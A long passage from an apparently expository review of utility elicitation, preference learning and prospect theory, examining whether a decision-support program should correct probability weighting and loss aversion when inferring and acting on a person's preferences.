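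The program's estimates of the weights therefore depend partly on where the centre of the polyhedron is. The mixed questions contain the missing information because they involve two non-zero outcomes, but the program fixes the weights before asking them and can then adjust only the values. In the researchers' example of a ratio question, the person is indifferent at a 47.8% chance of the largest gain, which the program converts into a ratio of 1.019. The functions the researchers give for the simulated person imply a ratio of 1.055 (the paper states 1.023), so an error in the weights has carried over to the values.

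This ambiguity may be why the errors levelled off after about 35 loss questions, and after about 20 mixed questions for the value function as a whole. More gain and loss questions cannot remove the ambiguity, although Zhang, Delage and Xu suggest that more questions may reduce the errors further. It would be better to use the answers to the mixed questions to correct the weights as well, but this would make the optimisation problem harder.

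With ten possible losses in the financial position, a single worst-case calculation took more than half an hour, and the program has to repeat it to find the right amount of cash. An approximation reduced the time to between 10 seconds and two minutes. The researchers proved that each cut goes through the polyhedron's centre and that the polyhedron shrinks when its dimensions stay fixed. They did not prove that it shrinks to a point. According to *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, it is an open question whether this ever happens with the standard polyhedral method. That paper proves that a variant converges, but only for people who maximise expected utility.

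People will sometimes answer wrongly, particularly because questions that cut through the centre tend to offer options they value almost equally. Even rounding the amounts can reverse an inequality. The researchers propose allowing a limited total error, or letting a fixed share of the answers be wrong, but leave testing this to future work.

They also compared their method with standard formulas, which estimated the weights about as well as their method did but the value function clearly worse. But they fitted the formulas to their own method's estimates instead of to the simulated person's answers, and that person's value function did not have the form the formulas assume. A comparison with DEEP would be fairer.

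### Decisions that nobody asked about

People's everyday choices reveal their preferences. Observing those choices spares people an interview and avoids the risk that they judge a hypothetical gamble differently from a real one, but the observer cannot choose which gambles they face.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that a decision maker's uncertainty makes it easier for an observer to learn their preferences. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating a patient who isn't having one or by failing to treat a patient who is. Only the relative loss from these mistakes affects the doctor's choices, so the losses can be set to c for unnecessary treatment and 1 − c for a missed heart attack, with zero loss for correct decisions.

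If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

The doctor therefore treats every patient whose probability is at least c. An observer who knows each patient's probability can find c by finding the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. If the doctor treats from 10% upwards, c is 0.1, and a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

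If the tests were perfect, every q would be 0 or 1. Any doctor would treat the patients with heart attacks and send the others home, whatever the value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of such decisions can identify c. Likewise, no government would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly reliable negative test. Its decision reveals how it weighs freedom of movement against public health only when the traveller has symptoms and no test result. Similarly, choices between sure outcomes reveal the order of a person's utilities but not their spacing.

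The number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to 1/(p_c × ε), where ε is the desired precision and p_c measures how common cases near the threshold c are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the observer needs about 72 decisions to be 95% sure of finding c to within 0.05. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 740. A program that could make up its own cases would need four questions.

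The result assumes that the doctor minimises expected cost, as under expected utility, and that doctor and observer agree on the probabilities. If the doctor instead sees each mistake as a loss and weights probabilities by a function w, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter for losses, 0.69, then treating is at least as good as not treating when w(1 − q)c ≤ w(q)(1 − c). A doctor who treats from 10% upwards would then regard a missed heart attack as about 4.6 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, compared with nine times under expected utility.

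The observer cannot tell which is right. Each option is a gamble with a single non-zero outcome, and all the decisions together yield only one number, the threshold. Any other ratio of costs would give the same threshold under a suitable weighting function. Data from more patients would make the estimate of the threshold more precise, but would not show which ratio is right.

### Goals and mistakes

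Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a much more general version of this argument in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They divide any explanation of behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Prospect theory is an explanation of this kind if one regards u as the goal and the probability weights as part of the planner. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs fit it perfectly:

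- The person is perfectly rational, and their goal is to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, always does the worst thing possible, and has the opposite goal.
- The person has no goal at all, and the planner is just a list of what they do in each situation.

More data do not help, because each pair can be made to fit whatever the person does next. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring the simplest explanation does not rule these pairs out either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Each of the three pairs needs only a description of the behaviour and a few additional lines. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour, so none can be much shorter. The true explanation is probably longer, because it also has to separate the person's goals from their biases.

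The $3,000 experiment is a less extreme example. A person who makes both popular choices may have a planner that overweights certainty. But they could also be maximising expected utility, if winning nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 is a worse outcome for them than simply winning nothing. Their attraction to certainty would then be part of their goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs assumptions about how goals and behaviour are connected, and cannot get them from behaviour alone. The assumptions need not be very strong. If a person applies the same u and w to every gamble on gains, and u depends only on the amount of money, the three contrived explanations are ruled out. The person's answers about gambles with two non-zero prizes then determine both functions.

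Laidlaw and Russell also accept that, in general, nobody can learn a person's preferences from flawed decisions, and they too restrict the flaws. Suppose the doctor ignores one of the test results but makes the best use of the others. The decisions look inconsistent to an observer who uses all the results, because the doctor sometimes treats a patient with a low probability and sends home one with a higher probability. An observer who knows which result the doctor ignores can recalculate the probabilities without it and find the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can recover c exactly even without knowing what the doctor ignores, provided that the possible blind spots meet a smoothness condition and, as before, the decisions involve uncertainty.

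A person's choices can be evidence against assumptions like these. For example, if two tradeoff series with different reference outcomes imply differently shaped utility functions, no single pair of utility function u and weighting function w fits the person's choices. But when a pair does fit, we cannot tell from the choices whether the weights are a mistake. A student who turns down a 70% chance of $80 for a sure $30 may be misjudging the odds, or may value not having to wonder whether the book will sell.

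## How well prospect theory describes people's answers

Correcting a recorded utility for probability weighting helps only if the person weights probabilities in roughly the assumed way. A great deal of evidence supports the average weighting curve, but there is also growing evidence that a curve that fits one kind of question can fit another badly.

### The average curve

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The mean *likelihood sensitivity* (γ in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, α in Prelec's) was 0.68. A value of 1 means no distortion of this kind, and the closer the value is to 0, the less the weight changes as the probability moves between 0 and 1.

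Its meaning is easiest to see in a third common formula, which works with odds:

w / (1 − w) = δ × (p / (1 − p))^γ

Here δ raises or lowers the whole curve, but its mean was 0.98, so it has almost no effect. With γ = 0.68, doubling the odds of winning multiplies the weight, also expressed as odds, by 1.6 instead of 2. A 10% chance gets a weight of 0.18 and a 90% chance gets 0.81.

The direction of the effect is among the most secure findings in this field. Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% probability that a new study would find a sensitivity below 1. The size of the effect is much less certain. They could explain only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity, even using many features of the studies.

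The choice of formula matters too. For the student whose underlying utility for $30 is 0.6, a sensitivity of 0.68 gives a recorded utility of 0.65 under the odds formula, slightly less than 0.70 under Prelec's, and 0.72 under Tversky and Kahneman's. Tversky and Kahneman's formula gives 0.79 when γ = 0.61. Since the book has a 70% chance of selling, the program gives the right advice without any correction under the odds formula and Prelec's.

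The method of asking predicted the estimates best. Lists in which the probability changes from line to line gave higher sensitivity than lists of certainty equivalents, and a fair share of them gave values above 1. Standard gamble queries also vary the probability, so a program that uses them with a weighting function estimated from certainty equivalents may overcorrect. Imai and colleagues warn, however, that the studies also differed in other ways.

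Researchers obtained these estimates by assuming prospect theory, so the estimates don't test it against rival theories. More than 80% of the tasks also used gambles with only two outcomes, and for such gambles several other theories are special cases of prospect theory. The more revealing experiments use gambles for which the theories predict different choices.

### What happens next to certainty

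Andreoni and Sprenger gave 76 students gambles such as a chance p of $10, otherwise $30. For each gamble, the students indicated the q that made a chance q of $30, otherwise nothing, seem equally good to them. As p rises, the first gamble gets worse, so q should fall.

Under expected utility, q falls in a straight line as the chance of $10 rises. Under prospect theory, q should drop sharply as the $10 becomes certain, because people overweight the last small chance of $30 and so lose a lot when it disappears. With the standard parameters, q should fall from 58% when the chance of $10 is 95% to 42% when the $10 is certain. The students' average was 54% in both cases.

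The answers lay close to a straight line except near certainty. There, 29 of the 76 students valued the lower amount for sure more highly than a gamble with a 95% chance of that amount and a 5% chance of a higher one, for at least one of three pairs of amounts. This breaks a more basic rule than independence, because the gamble never pays less than the lower amount.

The same students gave certainty equivalents, which produced the usual weighting curve, with γ = 0.73. The curve tended to be more pronounced for students who broke the rule more often, although the correlation was modest. Andreoni and Sprenger suggest that some people place extra value on sure money and otherwise maximise expected utility. A researcher who fitted prospect theory to these people's certainty equivalents would then mistake that extra value for probability weighting.

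On this account, a standard gamble overstates the utility of every intermediate outcome. The usual correction for probability weighting properly lowers the utilities of good outcomes, but it raises those of poor outcomes, which are already too high. For example, it raises a recorded utility of 0.10 to 0.19.

Comparisons between two gambles would need no correction, and correcting them would introduce error. Suppose someone whose underlying utility for x is 0.60 finds a 35% chance of x as good as a 21% chance of the best outcome. Expected utility gives the correct value, 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60, but prospect theory with γ = 0.61 gives 0.77.

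### Losses that people do not treat as losses

Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, tested the full theory, including loss aversion. They gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each between two gambles, and paid them for one choice picked at random. Some choices offered only gains, while others came with money that the participant could lose. Net prizes went up to $70 for the undergraduates and $750 for the MBA students.

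Most participants subtracted the loss from the money they had just received and judged the gamble by what they would take home. For example, a person given $70 who then risks losing $35 of it would treat that loss as a gain of $35. Rank-dependent utility described the choices best, both for individuals and for the group. It uses prospect theory's weights for gains but has no reference point. Expected utility also described the choices better than prospect theory in many cases.

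For these people, a program should correct for probability weighting but not for loss aversion, so a stated probability equivalent of 0.90 becomes 0.71 instead of 0.65. But people may part easily with money an experimenter has just given them, and Harrison and Swarthout found more support for prospect theory when participants had earned the money. They also tested whether people accept losses that the experimenter has labelled as losses. In a standard gamble query, the suspected reference point is the sure outcome, and no outcome is labelled as a loss, so their result does not rule out loss aversion there.

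### Mistakes that look like violations

Random error can produce what looks like probability weighting in someone who has none. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) explains why, and the $3,000 experiment can serve as an example.

Suppose everyone maximises expected utility, with u($3,000) = 0.9 and u($4,000) = 1. Everyone prefers the safer option in both questions. Its expected utility is 0.9 against 0.8 in the first question, but only 0.225 against 0.2 in the second, because all the probabilities are a quarter as large. A random error of a given size is therefore more likely to change someone's answer in the second question. With Chen and Liu's error model and σ = 0.05, 88% of people choose the safer option in the first question and 62% in the second.

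If the errors are independent, 33% of people switch from the safer option to the riskier one, and only 7% switch the other way. Starmer argued against careless mistakes as the explanation because people switch mainly in one direction. The example shows that mistakes can also produce this pattern if the two options are closer in value in one question than in the other.

Error can also hide a real effect. If u($3,000) is 0.7 instead, everyone prefers the riskier option, and the share taking the safer one rises from 12% to 38%. A group that contains both kinds of people might show no change.

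This kind of error can explain only a limited fall in the share of people choosing the safer option. Anyone who prefers that option should still choose it at least half the time, so the share choosing it in the second question cannot be less than half the share in the first. In the original experiment the share fell from 80% to 35%, slightly below the 40% minimum. Even a fall to 40% would require people to guess at random in the second question, so error is unlikely to be the full explanation.

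A program that treats a person's two answers as free of error will interpret any mistake in them as probability weighting. It may then adjust a utility estimate that was already correct.

### Three choices from one set of gambles

McGranaghan and colleagues reduced this problem by asking people to name amounts. If the errors in the amounts average out to zero, so do the errors in the difference between two averages. They also linked three questions that earlier researchers had usually studied separately. In one set, the person finds the prize H that makes each of these pairs equally good:

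- **A or B:** $24 for sure, or an 80% chance of H
- **A or B′:** $24 for sure, or a 24% chance of H and a 70% chance of $24
- **C or D:** a 30% chance of $24, or a 24% chance of H

Any remaining probability is on winning nothing. B′ gives the person A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Replacing a 70% chance of $24 with a 70% chance of nothing turns A into C and B′ into D. Under independence, the same H makes the person indifferent between the two options in all three pairs.

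The first and third pairs together test the common-ratio effect. The second and third test the *common-consequence effect*, the kind of switch the money managers made when a payment common to both options disappeared. The first and second show whether people like a mixture of A and B more than they should.

The researchers recruited 2,102 people online and tested 20 combinations of the chance of winning in B and the factor that scales it down (0.3 in the example). Earlier research had covered little of this range. Of 143 common-ratio experiments, 48 used exactly the probabilities from the $3,000 questions. The table compares the average answers for two of the combinations with prospect theory's predictions under the standard parameters. In the second combination, B is a 50% chance of H and the sure amount is $15.

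| Pair | 80% chance: answers | 80% chance: prospect theory | 50% chance: answers | 50% chance: prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | $42 | $42 | $40 | $40 |
| A or B′ | $39 | $47 | $33 | $43 |
| C or D | $36 | $27 | $36 | $22 |

A lower amount means people are more willing to take the risk. The 80% case is close to the textbook examples, and both classic effects appear, since people need a lower amount in the third pair than in the first or second. In the 50% case, the common-ratio effect still appears, but the common-consequence effect reverses. People also accept the mixture B′ at a much lower prize than B. At a prize of $36, the average answers imply that A is better than B, but B′ is better than A.

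This second pattern appeared across much of the range, and it is inconsistent with all the leading models under the usual assumptions. It was the most common of the 27 possible patterns in individual answers, but it accounted for only 15% of answers. The two classic effects occurred together in 21%. The researchers found the same average results when they asked for simple choices instead of amounts, with prizes selected so that errors would roughly balance.

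In the top row, people compare a sure amount with a gamble on a single prize. The standard parameters predict their answers to within $4 for all four chances of winning in the experiment, which is encouraging for a program that corrects standard gambles. But questions of this kind cannot separate utility from weights, so a good prediction does not show that the utilities are right.

For the other rows, McGranaghan and colleagues fitted prospect theory to all 60 average answers in the experiment, using one utility function and one weighting function. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula, the model fit worse than predicting the average amount every time, and the utility function had an exponent of 0.80. With a weighting curve that could take almost any shape, the model explained only a quarter of the variation, and the exponent fell to 0.35.

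On the scale where $80 is worth 1, $30 would be worth 0.46 to the student under the first utility function and 0.71 under the second. With a 70% chance of a sale, the program would consign the book under the first function and sell it under the second. The averages don't describe any particular student, but they show how a model that fits poorly can cause errors in the estimated utility function.

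The researchers propose a different model, *upside potential*, in which a gamble is worth

expected utility + (chance of winning anything) × (expected value of φ for the winnings)

where φ is a second function that measures the appeal of a prize. B′ is attractive because it keeps a high chance of winning something and adds a chance of a larger prize. With five parameters, the model explained 76% of the variation. They built it after seeing the data, though, so it still needs a test on new answers.

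If every outcome in a gamble counts as a win, the chance of winning is 1 and the model reduces to expected utility, with u + φ as the utility function. Tradeoff questions that use only such outcomes would measure this sum correctly. Hines and Larson's method would be less reliable, because it finds p* with gambles that may pay nothing and then applies p* to gambles that always pay something.

Choosing a correction for each person from data like these would be hard. The researchers asked some questions twice and estimated that real differences between people explain about half of the variation in the amounts they named. Such differences explain only 25–31% of the variation in the gap between two amounts, which reveals the violations, so most of the apparent variation in how individuals violate expected utility is noise.

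### Does rank matter?

In the 1992 version of prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested this directly in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*. They used a gamble with a 40% chance of X, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, where Z is the lowest. They raised Y by $5 and asked people how far Z would have to fall to make the gamble just as good as before. This measures the weight on Y relative to the weight on Z.

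If X moves from just above Y to just below it, no probability changes, but Y becomes the best outcome. With γ = 0.61, the weight on Y rises from 0.16 to 0.32, while the weight on Z stays at 0.47. If utility is nearly straight over such small amounts, the necessary reduction in Z should rise from about $1.80 to $3.40. Bernheim and Sprenger found no evidence that the weights were even modestly sensitive to rank.

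Prospect theory could still explain this if people weighted probabilities almost linearly, but Bernheim and Sprenger rule that out with a second measurement, in which they varied the probabilities. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger write in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (2022) that prospect theory can fit one set of answers only with linear weighting and the other only with highly nonlinear weighting. The 1979 version, which does not use ranks, also fails, because it predicts dominated choices that people did not make. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike complex gambles, and that their liking for certainty is a special case of this.

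Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, reply that the experiment captured heuristics instead of preferences. For instance, a participant might ignore X because it is the same in both gambles and trade Y against Z. Wakker (2023), in *A Criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) Tests of Rank Dependence*, repeats the objection and adds that the experiment could not identify utility and probability weights separately. He also notes that earlier researchers had reported many violations of rank dependence.

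The objection about heuristics is a better defence of prospect theory than of its use in elicitation, because an elicitation program also asks people to adjust one number until two gambles seem equally good. If they use a shortcut, the program records its result.

Some of the questions work whichever side is right. If each outcome's weight depends only on its own probability, w(1 − p) replaces 1 − w(p) in a tradeoff question. This weight is still the same in every question, so it cancels and the steps remain equal. The same substitution leaves Hines and Larson's formula for the midpoint unchanged. Both methods also compare gambles with equal numbers of outcomes, so a dislike of additional outcomes should cancel too. A standard gamble compares one outcome with two, so this dislike would make it overestimate the sure outcome's utility.

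Van de Kuilen and Wakker's midweight method, by contrast, relies on rank dependence, as does the argument that gambles with two non-zero prizes can identify both utility and weights. If the weights need not add up to 1, a program may measure utility correctly with tradeoff questions and still be unable to predict the person's choices.

### Weighting without probabilities

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asks whether the weights have anything to do with risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones. In the ordinary version, a computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the *mirror* version, it paid the average of all the boxes, so the example set paid $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror version at a different amount is making a mistake that costs money.

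Participants nevertheless made much the same errors in both versions. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and the pattern reversed for losses. Something like loss aversion also appeared where no loss was possible. Participants who deviated most in the mirrors tended to deviate most in the gambles. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a liking or dislike of risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth.

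Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on the article, argue that the participants were confused. Three quarters had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These participants chose a plainly worse option 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies, and their answers produced the similarity between gambles and mirrors.

A simple calculation shows how confusion could have this effect. Suppose a fifth of the participants pick a value between $0 and $25 at random, and the others value every mirror correctly. The average value is then $4.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $20.50 for a mirror worth $22.50. Dividing by $25 gives apparent weights of 0.18 and 0.82, almost exactly those that the average curve in the meta-analysis assigns to chances of 10% and 90%. The median answer, however, would still be correct.

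This is why the two sides disagree about whether to use the mean or the median. In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea accepts that the pattern seems to disappear in the median answer of participants who made no errors. But it remains in the mean, and he considers the median a poor summary of these answers. Careless answers alone cannot explain all of the older evidence, because Tversky and Kahneman reported medians and found the pattern in nearly all of their students.

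On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn also objects that the article does not explain how complexity would produce the same predictions as prospect theory. Oprea answers in *Reply to Data Colada* that he did not set out to reject the theory, which may describe behaviour without describing preferences.

If Oprea is right, removing the probability weights from a person's answers helps but may not be enough. With the standard parameters, a 90% chance of $25 is worth about $17. Someone who also values the mirror at $17 is not revealing an attitude to risk, and any curvature the program finds in their utility function may be part of the same mistake. Asking about a few mirrors could help detect this, provided the person has understood the instructions.

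It may also be possible to prevent the mistake. Imai and colleagues describe an experiment by Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider in which people had a full description of each gamble and also saw samples of what it paid. The samples added no information, but the insensitivity to probability disappeared. If a program showed the student twenty imaginary attempts to sell the book, fourteen of them successful, the student's answers might need less correction than if it only stated a 70% chance. Applying the standard correction to those answers would be wrong.

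## Which utility function the program should maximise

Suppose the student follows prospect theory and the program has measured the student's utility and weighting functions exactly. $30 has an underlying utility of 0.6, and a 70% chance has a weight of 0.53. The student would sell the textbook, because 0.6 is more than 0.53. A program that maximises expected underlying utility would consign it, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. The program's designer needs a reason for overruling a choice that the program could have predicted.

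### The argument for correction

The reason can be set out in four steps:

1. Prospect theory generates the person's answers.
2. Probability weighting and loss aversion are errors, and not part of what the person wants.
3. The utility function inside prospect theory is the one whose expectation the program should maximise.
4. The program should therefore strip the weights and the loss aversion out of the answers, and pick the decision with the highest expected utility.

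Hines assumes that users follow prospect theory but believes they should be trying to maximise expected utility, so he thinks a program should maximise it for them. Bleichrodt and colleagues took the same position in 2001 for professionals who decide on a client's behalf. Hines calls expected utility's status as the rational model "uncontentious", which is too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) also describes expected utility as the prevailing theory, but lists four major challenges to it, including risk aversion.

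Experiments on rank and complexity cast doubt on the first step. The second and third need a defence even if the first is true.

### Where is the mistake?

Some choices are plainly mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of households that pay one energy supplier more than a rival charges for an identical product, even though they would rather pay less.

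The student's sale is different. Infante and colleagues ask where the error is in such choices. The program has told the student that the chance of a sale is 70%, and the student would say 70% if asked. They behave *as if* they thought it was 53%, but they don't think so. They also didn't try to calculate an expected utility and make a mistake. Infante and colleagues argue that expected utility is a first approximation to people's choices, not to the reasoning behind them. If so, a departure from the formula isn't evidence of faulty reasoning.

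Loss aversion is easier to fault. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then chose whether to sell it back. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. The wording of the choice hardly seems to justify the difference, but we cannot tell from the inconsistency whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

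The gap between probability equivalents and certainty equivalents is an inconsistency of the same kind, but probability weighting alone does not produce it. A student who weights probabilities but counts every outcome as a gain sells the book however the program frames the question. This student violates only the independence axiom, so the case for removing the weights depends on whether rationality requires independence.

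Some evidence also suggests that part of the weighting is a mistake by people's own standards. Their insensitivity to probability disappeared in the experiment that showed them samples of what each gamble paid, and a real dislike of risk should persist after people see a few samples.

### The student sees the arithmetic

The program can present the second step to the student directly. It could show a picture of 100 used textbooks, 70 sold for $80 each and 30 unsold. It could add that, according to the student's own answers, $30 has a utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $80, while consigning has an average utility of 0.7.

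Suppose the student says that they hadn't realised how often the book would sell, and consigns it. The weight of 0.53 was then a mistake by their own standard, and the program would have been right to correct it. (Some students will change their minds only because a computer has shown them a calculation, which is weaker evidence.)

Now suppose the student studies the same picture and still sells. They might explain that they would regret turning down $30 if they then got nothing. In that case the program has described the outcomes badly, because getting nothing after refusing $30 is worse for this student than just getting nothing. If it is worse by more than a third of the utility difference between nothing and $80, selling has the higher expected utility.

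But the student might say that they know the odds and would rather be sure of getting something than do better on average. This student hasn't misread a probability or overlooked an outcome. To overrule them, the program's designer would have to claim that this preference is irrational.

### Caring about more than the average

Allais thought the student's choice to sell was perfectly rational, because a reasonable person can care about how widely the possible utilities are spread as well as about their average. Consigning gives the student a utility of either 1 or 0, with an average of 0.7, while selling gives 0.6 for certain. The student gives up 0.1 of average utility to avoid the spread, and with only one book to sell, they would never receive the average anyway.

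Defenders of expected utility usually reply that utility already includes the person's attitude to risk. A student who dislikes spread will demand a high probability before giving up the $30, so the program records a high utility for it, and adjusting for spread again would count that dislike twice. This is a good defence of the recorded utility of 0.79, which does lead to the advice to sell. But it fails once 0.79 has been replaced with 0.60, because the correction removes whatever caution the student expressed through the weights, and nothing else in the calculation represents that caution.

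The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a full theory in which such weights are rational. As the BSPS review of *Risk and Rationality* explains, her book opposes Leonard Savage's version of expected utility as a standard for rational choice, whatever its merits as a description. In her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, a gamble on two outcomes is worth

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

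where p is the chance of the better outcome. The arithmetic is the same as in rank-dependent weighting, with r in place of w, but r has nothing to do with misjudging p. It measures how much a chance p of doing better than the worst outcome matters to the person. Buchak holds that people may differ in this respect just as they may differ in what they want.

Her defence covers only part of prospect theory. It does not support loss aversion that depends on how a question is worded, and it suits some weighting functions better than others. A person with r(p) = p² is cautious at every probability. The student with γ = 0.61 is cautious about a textbook with a 70% chance of selling but risk-seeking about an obscure book with a 10% chance. The student may value both safety and hope, but insensitivity to probability explains the pattern at least as well.

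### Plans that change halfway

The main argument for independence as a rule of rationality concerns decisions made in several steps. Someone who makes both popular choices in the $3,000 experiment prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose this person owns a ticket with a 25% chance of winning $3,000 in a draw.

1. Before the draw, someone offers to exchange the prize for an 80% chance of $4,000, at a charge of $1. The person now has to compare a 25% chance of $3,000 with a 20% chance of $4,000, so they accept.
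2. If they win the draw, the same trader offers to change the prize back to a sure $3,000 for another $1. They accept again.

They end up $2 poorer if they win the draw and $1 poorer if they lose it, compared with keeping the original ticket. Someone whose preferences satisfy independence would never make both exchanges.

The trap works only if the person ignores the past at the second step. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, denies that they have to. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has picked the daughter, she does not want to toss it again, even though she again faces a choice between giving the treat to a child and tossing a coin, because the son has had his chance. In the same way, the winner of the draw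 can remember having run a 75% risk of getting nothing. For Machina, that risk is still relevant after the person has borne it. The winner can therefore keep to the original plan and refuse the second exchange.

Others argue that a person can instead avoid the problem by sticking to a plan simply because they made it, or by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first. A program makes it easier to stick to a plan, since it can carry out the whole plan without anyone reconsidering halfway.

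A drawback of Machina's reply is that it makes the right choice depend on risks that are already over, so an adviser would have to know the person's history. But the argument he is answering is also weaker than it seems. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never exchanges anything is safe from every such trader, yet has no coherent preferences. The argument also has little relevance to the student, because the student's decision has only one step.

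### Two cautious people

Even if independence is binding, the third step of the argument does not follow. Suppose Ann values every dollar up to $100 equally and gives a chance p the weight p². Ben does not weight probabilities, but his utility is the square root of the amount. Both find an even chance of $100 as good as a sure $25. They agree about every gamble with a single prize, because the value Ann gives to a chance p of x dollars, p²x, is the square of the value Ben gives it, p√x.

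Ann and Ben both choose $30 over a 50% chance of $100, Ann because of how she weights probabilities and Ben because of his utility function. A program that corrects for probability weighting would accept Ben's choice but tell Ann to gamble, since her expected $50 is more than $30. It would override the same caution only when that caution comes from probability weights.

A defender of correction can point out that Ann violates independence in her other choices and Ben never does. But Ann could become consistent in more than one way. She could keep her utility function, drop her weights and stop caring about risk. Or she could adopt Ben's utility function, which would preserve every choice she has made between single prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that a person who meets the axioms maximises the expectation of *some* utility function, but not that this function is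 the one in prospect theory.

The best reason to prefer the underlying utility is its stability. If prospect theory is right, different methods of asking all lead to the same underlying utility, whereas the recorded utility changes with the method. This stability makes the underlying utility the better measurement, but it does not show that Ann would rather give up her caution than revise her other answers.

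Savage had to make this kind of choice himself. Infante and colleagues recount how he first responded to two questions from Allais:

| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violates his own axioms. He then imagined the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets pay the same under both gambles, so only the other 11 matter. For those 11, both pairs offer the same choice between $500,000 for sure and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage preferred the sure sum, so he kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

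A correcting program might well have revised the choice that Savage kept. Let $2,500,000 have a utility of 1. With γ = 0.61, prospect theory implies Savage's original choices, Gambles 1 and 4, if the utility of $500,000 is between about 0.68 and 0.95. Expected utility recommends Gambles 1 and 3 only if that utility is above 0.91. For most of the range, it recommends Gambles 2 and 4, so the program would have kept Savage's choice of Gamble 4 and changed his choice of Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

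Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with Savage's reflections, but they see no reason to think his answer was the only correct one. He happened to trust his feeling about the 11 tickets more than his feelings about the original questions.

### The agent inside

Infante and colleagues also object to how correction seems to require us to picture a person. They call the general approach *preference purification*, since it treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, it assumes an "inner rational agent" with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. Psychologists have studied the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent gets its coherent preferences.

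Infante and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that better reasoning need not produce fixed preferences. Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner shares Joe's feelings but has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not settle which is better overall, he can follow his inclination, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning. If he had to have a fixed preference, he would need to make one up, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it. Likewise, a student who understands a 70% chance perfectly may still have no settled view of how much average utility to give up for certainty.

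*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification does not require an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality from structural rationality. Roughly, the first concerns how people reason and the second whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be defined as preferences that fit together, without any claim about hidden reasoning. This answers the psychological objection, but it does not help Ann, because both of her repairs produce preferences that fit together.

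The philosopher Daniel Hausman also responded to Infante and colleagues, who had treated his work as the most developed defence of purification. In a rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising. Hausman regards preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, but good evidence only when nothing distorts them. On his view, the program should ultimately estimate how well each decision would turn out for the student.

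Infante and colleagues do accept a more modest use of the correction. An economist who maps unemployment has to give each job seeker one home address, even if the choice is partly arbitrary because some have two and some have none. Similarly, a doctor whose patient gives inconsistent answers can use the correction to build a single usable utility function, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend it in much the same way. They concede that it is controversial whether true underlying preferences exist, and offer their assumptions as the best available when someone has to decide on "quick and dirty data". Such a convention is useful when nobody has better information about the person's preferences, but it doesn't justify overruling a student who is present and disagrees.

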